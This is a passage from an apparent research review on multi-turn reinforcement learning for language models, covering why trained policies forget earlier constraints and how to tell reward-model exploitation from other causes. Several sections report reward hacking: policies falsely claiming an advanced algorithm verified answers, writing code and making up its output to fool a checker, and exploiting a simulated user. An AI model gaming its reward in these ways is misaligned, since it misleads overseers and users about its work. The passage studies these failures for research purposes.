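| Source of the histories | Reward includes later turns | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average, five turns |
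|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | No | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The policy itself | No | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Yes | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The policy itself (REFUEL) | Yes | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The policy in the first row, trained with ordinary single-turn RL, was the best of the four at turn 1, where there is no history, but by turn 5 it was no better than the starting model. Replacing the dataset histories with the policy's own raised the turn-5 figure by 9.4 points. The reward model received the whole conversation up to the reply in both cases, so truncated input cannot explain the difference. Each percentage comes from 500 test conversations, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The same change also raised the average with two other training algorithms, by 2.0 and 3.7 points.

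However, these overall preferences don't show whether the policy in the first row did worse because it dropped constraints, contradicted itself or wrote duller replies.

A policy can train on its own conversation histories while learning only from the last reply. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with histories in which the model's earlier replies have made it less accurate than it would be with all the facts in one message. The reward combines an answer check with a measure of how probable the reply would be for the untrained model if it had received those facts together. The paper reports that this works better than standard fine-tuning. It also used GPT-4o to diagnose failures on problems that the model could usually solve from one message, and GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. These are only one model's judgments, but they fit the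 experiments from the previous section in which deleting old replies restored much of the lost accuracy on some tasks.

### The same wrong answer five times

Single-turn RL can also make a policy worse at revising. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models problems to solve and responded to each wrong answer with a request to try again. They counted an answer as *effective* if the model had not already given it in that conversation. Models that had been through single-turn RL on checkable problems gave fewer effective answers than the versions from before that training:

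| Training algorithm | Model size | Effective answers, before | Effective answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32B | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5B | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5B | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7B | 57.6% | 51.7% |

The researchers also trained their own model. For nearly 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. The reward in such training checks the final answer to a self-contained problem, so there is no earlier conversation for the scorer to miss. Yet its repetition resembles that of a policy that suggests almond cake again after the user has objected to it.

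Liu and colleagues explain the repetition by how RL narrows the range of a model's answers. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, two independent attempts give the same answer with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer half the time and five others 10% of the time each. Two attempts then match 30% of the time. If training raises the favorite to 90% and leaves 2% for each of the others, they match 81% of the time. But the calculation treats the second attempt as if the model had never read the first one or the user's response. It explains why a model that ignores feedback repeats itself more after RL, and it takes the ignoring for granted.

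Their remedy keeps the same problems but trains the policy to retry. After a wrong answer, the policy receives "try again" and may continue for up to five turns. A correct answer gets a smaller reward the later it comes, and repeated answers get a penalty. On math problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 52.3% within five attempts before any RL, 79.7% after single-turn RL and 88.5% after multi-turn RL. Some of the gain over single-turn RL may come from the penalty rather than from training on retries.

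The middle figure also weakens the case against single-turn RL. The policy solved far more problems than the untrained model, and a model that is right the first time has nothing to revise. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, single-turn RL lowered five-attempt success from 75.2% to 66.8%, while multi-turn RL raised it to 85.2%. But on most of the nine tests, single-turn RL improved five-attempt success, though it also made models more repetitive.

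### Learning when to wait

Checkable training problems also contain all the information needed to solve them. Answering immediately is always right, so training does not reward a policy for waiting or asking questions. Premature answers are a large part of how models get lost when instructions arrive in pieces.

*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training prompts by having a second model remove one or two conditions from some problems, which makes them unsolvable. For these, the policy earns a reward of 1 if it asks for clarification, discusses the problem, hedges or declines, and 0 if it attempts an answer. Complete problems keep the usual answer check.

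The ICPO paper tests the policies on grade-school math problems revealed over several turns. Accuracy for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 35.4% before training, 47.2% after standard RL and 55.4% with ICPO. For a smaller model it was 17.0%, 26.1% and 32.8%. The paper claims an average gain of 75% over standard RL, but its figures show that gain only over the untrained models. ICPO's relative gains over standard RL are 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. The paper also argues that standard RL makes models more likely to get lost. Standard RL did make them answer directly more often, but their accuracy in these conversations still rose.

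ICPO trains the policy to write one reply to one prompt, not to hold conversations. The improvement therefore came from what the prompts contained and what was rewarded, not from practice responding to its own earlier replies. Some of the improvement may come from keeping the policy's answers varied. Another method, designed to prevent answers from narrowing, reached 51.6% with the larger model, a gain over standard RL about half as large as ICPO's.

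RLAAR, from *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives the policy practice in multi-turn conversation. The policy replies after each piece of a problem arrives, and its replies stay in the history. Training starts with whole problems and moves to problems split into more pieces as the policy improves. In most rollouts, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. In 10% of rollouts, some pieces never arrive, and the reward is 1 for abstaining.

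The main measure is accuracy on problems split across several messages, as a percentage of accuracy when the whole problem comes in one message. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 62.6% to 75.1% across four kinds of task, and the rate of abstaining when information was missing rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Fine-tuning the same model on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, left the main measure at 62.7%. This would be expected if a policy needs practice with its own mistakes, although the two kinds of training also differ in other ways.

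An experiment with a smaller model separates the practice from the abstention reward:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy retained in pieces | Abstains when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Multi-turn practice only | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| Practice, abstention reward in 10% of rollouts | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Practice, abstention reward in 50% of rollouts | 27.4% | 92.8% |

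Practice alone added 5.5 points, and the abstention reward added another 7.6. Without that reward, the policy became even more inclined to answer too early. The last row shows that training can still go wrong when the scores are correct. Every rewarded abstention was appropriate, but abstaining is easy to learn, and with so many unsolvable problems the policy began to abstain on solvable ones too.

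### An old instruction in the training data

The early Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with RLHF, forgot an opening instruction after a few turns. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a fix called Ghost Attention that changed the fine-tuning data but not the reward model.

The researchers took existing dialogues and added an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every user message. They then sampled a reply from the latest RLHF model, which readily followed the repeated instruction. Next, they deleted the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reply. The assistant messages in the middle might not follow the instruction, so the researchers excluded them from the training loss. In the dessert conversation, this would mean writing "no nuts" beside every request, collecting a nut-free recipe at turn 12, and training on that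 recipe with "no nuts" left only in turn 1.

The resulting model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, up to the limit of its context. It also kept following "always answer with haiku", a kind of instruction absent from the Ghost Attention training. So these models could use an old instruction once they had been trained on examples of doing so. The reward model may still have contributed to the forgetting, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. The report includes no test of whether RLHF had made the forgetting worse.

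Ghost Attention trains the model only on the last reply to a fixed history, so it is single-turn training too. Yang's single-turn RL, described earlier, also almost eliminated the decline over 30 turns. For dropped constraints, training on examples in which an old constraint still applies therefore seems to matter more than having the model write several replies during training.

A model may improve somewhat just from seeing long conversations in training. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request sent alone. Every request made sense by itself, so the model could have ignored the earlier turns, and a score of 50% would mean they did not make its replies worse. Olmo 3 7B, tuned on preferences from single-turn data, scored 35.0%. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations, less than 5% of the preference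 data, raised this to 41.2%, and adding 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. Other models wrote the assistant's turns in those conversations, so the policy still did not train on conversations containing its own turns.

In a controlled comparison on tool use, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on multi-turn examples lowered multi-turn performance, while fine-tuning on single-turn examples largely preserved it. Each result comes from one run, and the paper suggests that the quality of the multi-turn examples may have caused the drop.

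### When the consequences come later

When the reward covers only the next turn, the policy's lack of multi-turn practice is hard to separate from the reward model's limited context. The policy trains on a single turn, and the reward model lacks later turns that it needs to judge the reply. For instance, an early question about allergies may prove useful only several turns later. A reward model that scores the question right away cannot see those turns, however well it uses the history.

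The REFUEL comparison partly separates the effect of including later turns in the reward from the effect of training on the policy's own histories. With dataset histories, adding later turns to the reward raised the average from 51.5% to 54.2%. Switching to the policy's own histories without adding later turns produced the same gain, and the two changes together raised the average to 56.6%. But adding later turns alone did not reliably help. In a second test on the same dataset, with the user's messages fixed in advance, the policy trained on dataset histories with later turns in the reward won only 34.4% of comparisons with the starting model, against 70.4% for single-turn RL and 79.6% for REFUEL.

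Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, also found that single-turn training fell short even when the judge saw the outcome. They trained a teacher policy to explain topics to a simulated student, whose preferred way of learning the teacher doesn't know at the start. In one single-turn version, a judge compared two possible replies by predicting their effect on the lesson. In another, the lesson continued to the end from each reply before the judge compared the two lessons. The resulting policies were almost evenly matched, with the one trained on predictions winning 51.5% of comparisons. A multi-turn version, trained on judgments of whole lessons taught by the current policy, beat the two single-turn versions in 60% and 59% of comparisons.

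Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of how a conversation will go after a given reply become outdated as the policy changes. For example, asking early on how the student likes to learn becomes more useful once the teacher has learned to use the answer instead of lecturing anyway. With Gemini Ultra as the evaluator, the multi-turn policy beat the first single-turn version in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at three billion. Gemini had also supplied the training preferences, so these results measure how well the policies learned those preferences, which may not match what helps students.

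Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, build the later turns into the reward for each reply. For a reply $m$ to a history $h$, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(h, m, \text{future})\big],$$

where a simulated user and the policy produce the future turns. $R$ combines success at the task, a penalty for length and an LLM judge's rating of interactivity. A window $w$ sets how many future turns to simulate. With $w = 0$, the same three components score the conversation as it stands after the reply.

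In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words, without giving details. One reply guesses several of the details and supplies code, while another asks about them first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies get a task score of zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward includes two or three future turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to correct code. When Wu and colleagues trained policies to help write documents, those whose reward included future turns generally did better than those whose reward included none ($w = 0$). The rewards had the same components but covered different numbers of turns, so the result is good evidence that a next-turn reward can discourage useful questions.

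In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4%, though one complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". On a separate benchmark, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the starting model, but its rate on clear questions also rose, from about 10% to 28%. The reward covered the whole conversation and some of what followed, so neither a short window nor a next-turn view explains the extra questions. The interactivity rating is a more likely cause, since a needless question can still make a conversation look engaging.

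Sword Health's counseling policy picked up its recaps and closing questions during multi-turn RL, so a policy can also learn such habits while training on its own conversations.

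## How can exploitation be told apart from the other explanations?

If a model suggests an almond cake at turn 12 despite a constraint stated in turn 1, that response alone does not show why. The reward may have been higher for the violation or unaffected by it, the model may have been unable to use turn 1, or the policy may never have been trained on its own conversations. These explanations differ in when violations appear during training and how far back the violated constraint lies.

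| Explanation | Before RL | As training continues | At the edge of the scorer's window | If only the scorer's view widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Present, perhaps rare | Violations increase | The increase begins here | The increase disappears |
| Neglect | Absent or rare | Violations may drift upward | Losses are larger beyond it | Losses shrink |
| Base-model limits | Present at a similar rate | Little change | No jump | Little change |
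| Single-turn training | Possible, mainly in the policy's own conversations | May increase in those conversations | No jump | Little change |

The last two columns barely distinguish exploitation from neglect. A scorer that receives "no nuts" gives the almond cake a lower score, so training against it reduces violations even if the short-window scorer neither rewarded nor penalized nuts. This training may also reduce violations that the model was making before RL, as Yang's did. A drop in violations after lengthening the scorer's window therefore shows that the scorer's input matters, but not that the short-window scorer was rewarding violations.

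A rise in violations just past the edge of the reward model's window is better evidence against base-model limits. A model may use old messages less well than recent ones, but that gives no reason to expect failures to start exactly where the reward model's window ends. If violations rise for messages six or more turns back with a five-turn window, and nine or more turns back with an eight-turn window, the model's memory is not the cause.

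Nobody appears to have published that comparison. In the closest test, *ProCAP*, Zhong and colleagues trained policies with judges that received different numbers of later turns but the same number of earlier ones.

### The deciding experiment

The experiment needs one starting policy and a few thousand twelve-turn conversations, each with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden ingredient. The constraint appears one to eleven turns before the final request. In every run, the policy receives the whole conversation and writes only the last reply. The judge's weights and instructions also stay the same across runs. The runs differ in whether the judge receives the last three turns, the last eight or all twelve.

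Cutting turns also shortens the judge's input and removes facts unrelated to the constraint, so another run should give the judge all twelve turns with only the constraint blanked out. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses a similar method on the policy's input, replacing random sentences in a simulated user's messages with a marker while leaving the user, the task and the reward unchanged. Before any training, the researchers should check that the full-history judge penalizes violations at every distance from the constraint, because the widest window is meaningless if the judge ignores turn 1.

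A program then counts violations on new conversations at step 0 and every 50 steps thereafter. About 700 test conversations per distance would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 10% to 15%. That estimate accounts only for random variation between conversations. Training runs also vary by chance, so each version needs several runs.

The counts at step 0 matter. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment with the same structure on code. Two versions of a small coding model trained for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks, with the same five seeds. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other version's reward used about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both versions on new tasks.

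The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and an audit found that nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. The share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. The two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other on the new tasks. Zhang's interpretation is that the tests rewarded errors the model already made, with no sign that the policy learned to make more of them. Someone who had only the final figures might well have called this exploitation. The models were small and the runs short, so the result doesn't rule out growth in such errors elsewhere.

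### Choosing the control

Separating exploitation from neglect requires a run in which the policy keeps changing but the reward does not depend on whether the policy follows the constraint. A constant reward would not work, because GRPO cannot learn from it and the run would only measure the starting policy again.

Random rewards change the policy, sometimes a great deal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the math questions in the training prompts with random tokens and gave random rewards to a partly trained OLMo 2 model. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, provided that the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem. Results differ across models and setups, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes some experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse. *Checking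 the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), recommends random-reward baselines, and one belongs here too. It would show how much violations change under GRPO when the scores carry no information, but it would not reproduce the side effects of training on this judge's scores.

A closer control keeps the short-window judge and removes only its preference for or against violations. In each group of sampled replies, let $\bar r_B$ be the average score of those that break the constraint and $\bar r_K$ the average of those that keep it. Every reply that breaks the constraint then gets

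$$r_i' = r_i - (\bar r_B - \bar r_K),$$

while the others keep their scores. In the earlier group of eight desserts, this would lower the two nut recipes from 0.80 to 0.70. The judge's other preferences still operate within each kind of reply, so the policy can learn to write more appealing recipes, but a violation no longer earns more on average.

Here are invented violation rates for constraints beyond the short window, with the conclusion that each pattern would support:

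| Conclusion | Start | Short window | Short window, scores leveled | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 10% | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| Neglect | 10% | 22% | 21% | 3% |
| A base-model weakness that training can correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| A firm base-model limit | 30% | 30% | 31% | 28% |

In the first row, removing the judge's preference prevents most of the increase, so the preference must have caused most of it. In the second row, violations spread almost as much without the preference. Real results would probably show a mixture of the two. The leveled run can also miss some effects of the judge's preference. If the judge scores rich desserts higher, it will still reward the richer of two nut-free recipes, and a policy that learns to make richer recipes may add more nuts as a side effect. The experiment would count that as neglect, even though the judge's preference for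 richness led to it.

These runs all use fixed histories, so they cannot test single-turn training as an explanation. That test also requires each trained policy to hold whole conversations in which its own earlier replies stay in the history. Suppose the full-history policy breaks 3% of constraints on fixed histories but 15% in its own conversations. The judge's window cannot explain that gap. If the gap closes when training is rerun with the same judge but with the policy's own replies in the histories, the choice of histories caused it.

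A flat result would be harder to interpret, because practice on constraints inside the window may also help the policy keep following older ones. One version of the experiment should therefore put every constraint beyond the short window. The runs must also be long enough for exploitation to appear. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with biases planted in judges, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

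### Predicting which flaw a policy finds

Exploitation should also be predictable from the judge and the starting policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on LLM judges that compare a math answer with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind and gave each one an *exposure*,

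$$E = N\,p\,a,$$

where $N$ is the number of replies per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that show the pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the number of accepted exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 replies, so Lyu and colleagues planted them through fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern that was rare in one was common in another while the judge's acceptance rate stayed the same. Then they measured $p$ and $a$, recorded the exposures and trained with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 replies, with the judge as the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong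 but accepted replies showing it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in those runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

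In six additional runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one of these runs, the policy claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed its answer in 2.1% of replies, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. The policy gave an empty explanation of why the answer was correct in 0.6% of replies, and the judge accepted 90% of those. Exposure was 3.3 for the algorithm claim and 1.4 for the empty explanation, and the policy exploited the algorithm claim by step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit.

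All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere. The reason is probably how GRPO scales its advantages. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight replies in a group, each accepted reply has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This value is about 1.9 at $q = 20\%$, which is typical of hard problems, and 0.7 at 64%, which is typical of easy ones, so a trick that gets past the judge is worth much more when honest attempts usually fail.

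This is strong evidence for the role of exposure, partly because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. But the 12 successes come from only three starting policies, all versions of one small model, and from patterns the researchers had planted.

### Twenty accepted violations per step

For an illustration in conversation, suppose that the policy breaks an old constraint in 10% of its replies and the judge misses 80% of these violations. With 256 replies per step, the exposure is

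$$256 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 \approx 20.$$

That is about ten times the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation in their main runs. Models already drop constraints at rates like this, so nothing had to be planted.

Nobody has tested whether the result carries over. The math patterns replaced the whole answer, and the judge either accepted or rejected them, but an almond cake recipe may be excellent apart from the almonds, and most reward models give graded scores. The math patterns were also wrong for every problem, while nuts are a mistake only for some users.

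The largest difference may be how well the other replies in a group score. On hard math problems most of them fail, but a nut-free recipe usually scores well. Violations become more common only if their average score is above the group's. Suppose 10% of replies are violations, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 90% of the compliant replies. The average acceptance rate is then $0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 89\%$, so training would make violations rarer even though the judge accepts twenty of them at every step. If the judge accepts only 70% of the compliant replies, the average falls to 71% and violations become more common.

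Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of four runs in which they blocked a pattern by rule. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% for the policy's replies overall, and it never spread. They also tried a score that includes this comparison,

$$\frac{p\,(a-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

with $q$ now the judge's average acceptance rate for the starting policy. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better than exposure did.

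In conversation, the counterpart of a hard problem might be a constraint that makes a good score difficult to earn, such as "answer in under fifty words" when the judge favors detail. The deciding experiment should include both constraints like that and easy ones like "no nuts". Researchers could compute the score for each type before training and record which should deteriorate first if the model is exploiting the judge. Neglect gives no reason to expect that order.

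The judge's overall miss rate would be a poor substitute, because the effect on training also depends on which bad replies the judge accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with checkers that had known flaws. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below normal, because the word appeared alongside mostly sound working. When a checker accepted any answer containing "python", performance collapsed, because the model learned to write code and make up the output. In a separate test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at the start. So it matters what else the violating replies have in common. If policies that forget turn 1 also tend to write careless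 recipes, even a short-window judge will discourage them.

### When the policy exploits the user

Another possible cause in multi-turn RL is that the policy adapts to the simulated user instead of the scorer. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks such as bookings and returns. A program calculated the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state, so no judge read the conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user at two sampling temperatures. Its messages were highly predictable at 0.1 and varied more at 1.0.

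The policy trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with DeepSeek as the user, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The policy trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other policy's.

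Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the policy learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek. They don't show any such phrasings, so the policy may instead have overfit to one style of user. Either way, the training reward rose while an outside evaluation fell, which is the usual sign of an exploited reward model, even though this experiment had none.

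A short test can miss problems caused by the simulated user in training. In an exploratory comparison in *Not Every User Says It All*, policies trained with either of two simulators did better with their own after four passes through the data, but after eight the order had reversed. The main comparison avoids this problem by using fixed histories, so no simulated user takes part in training. Tests on whole conversations do need simulated users, and should use several that the policy did not train with, as *MIMESIS* (2026) did with nine. If violations rise only with the simulator used in training, the scorer's limited context window is probably not the cause.
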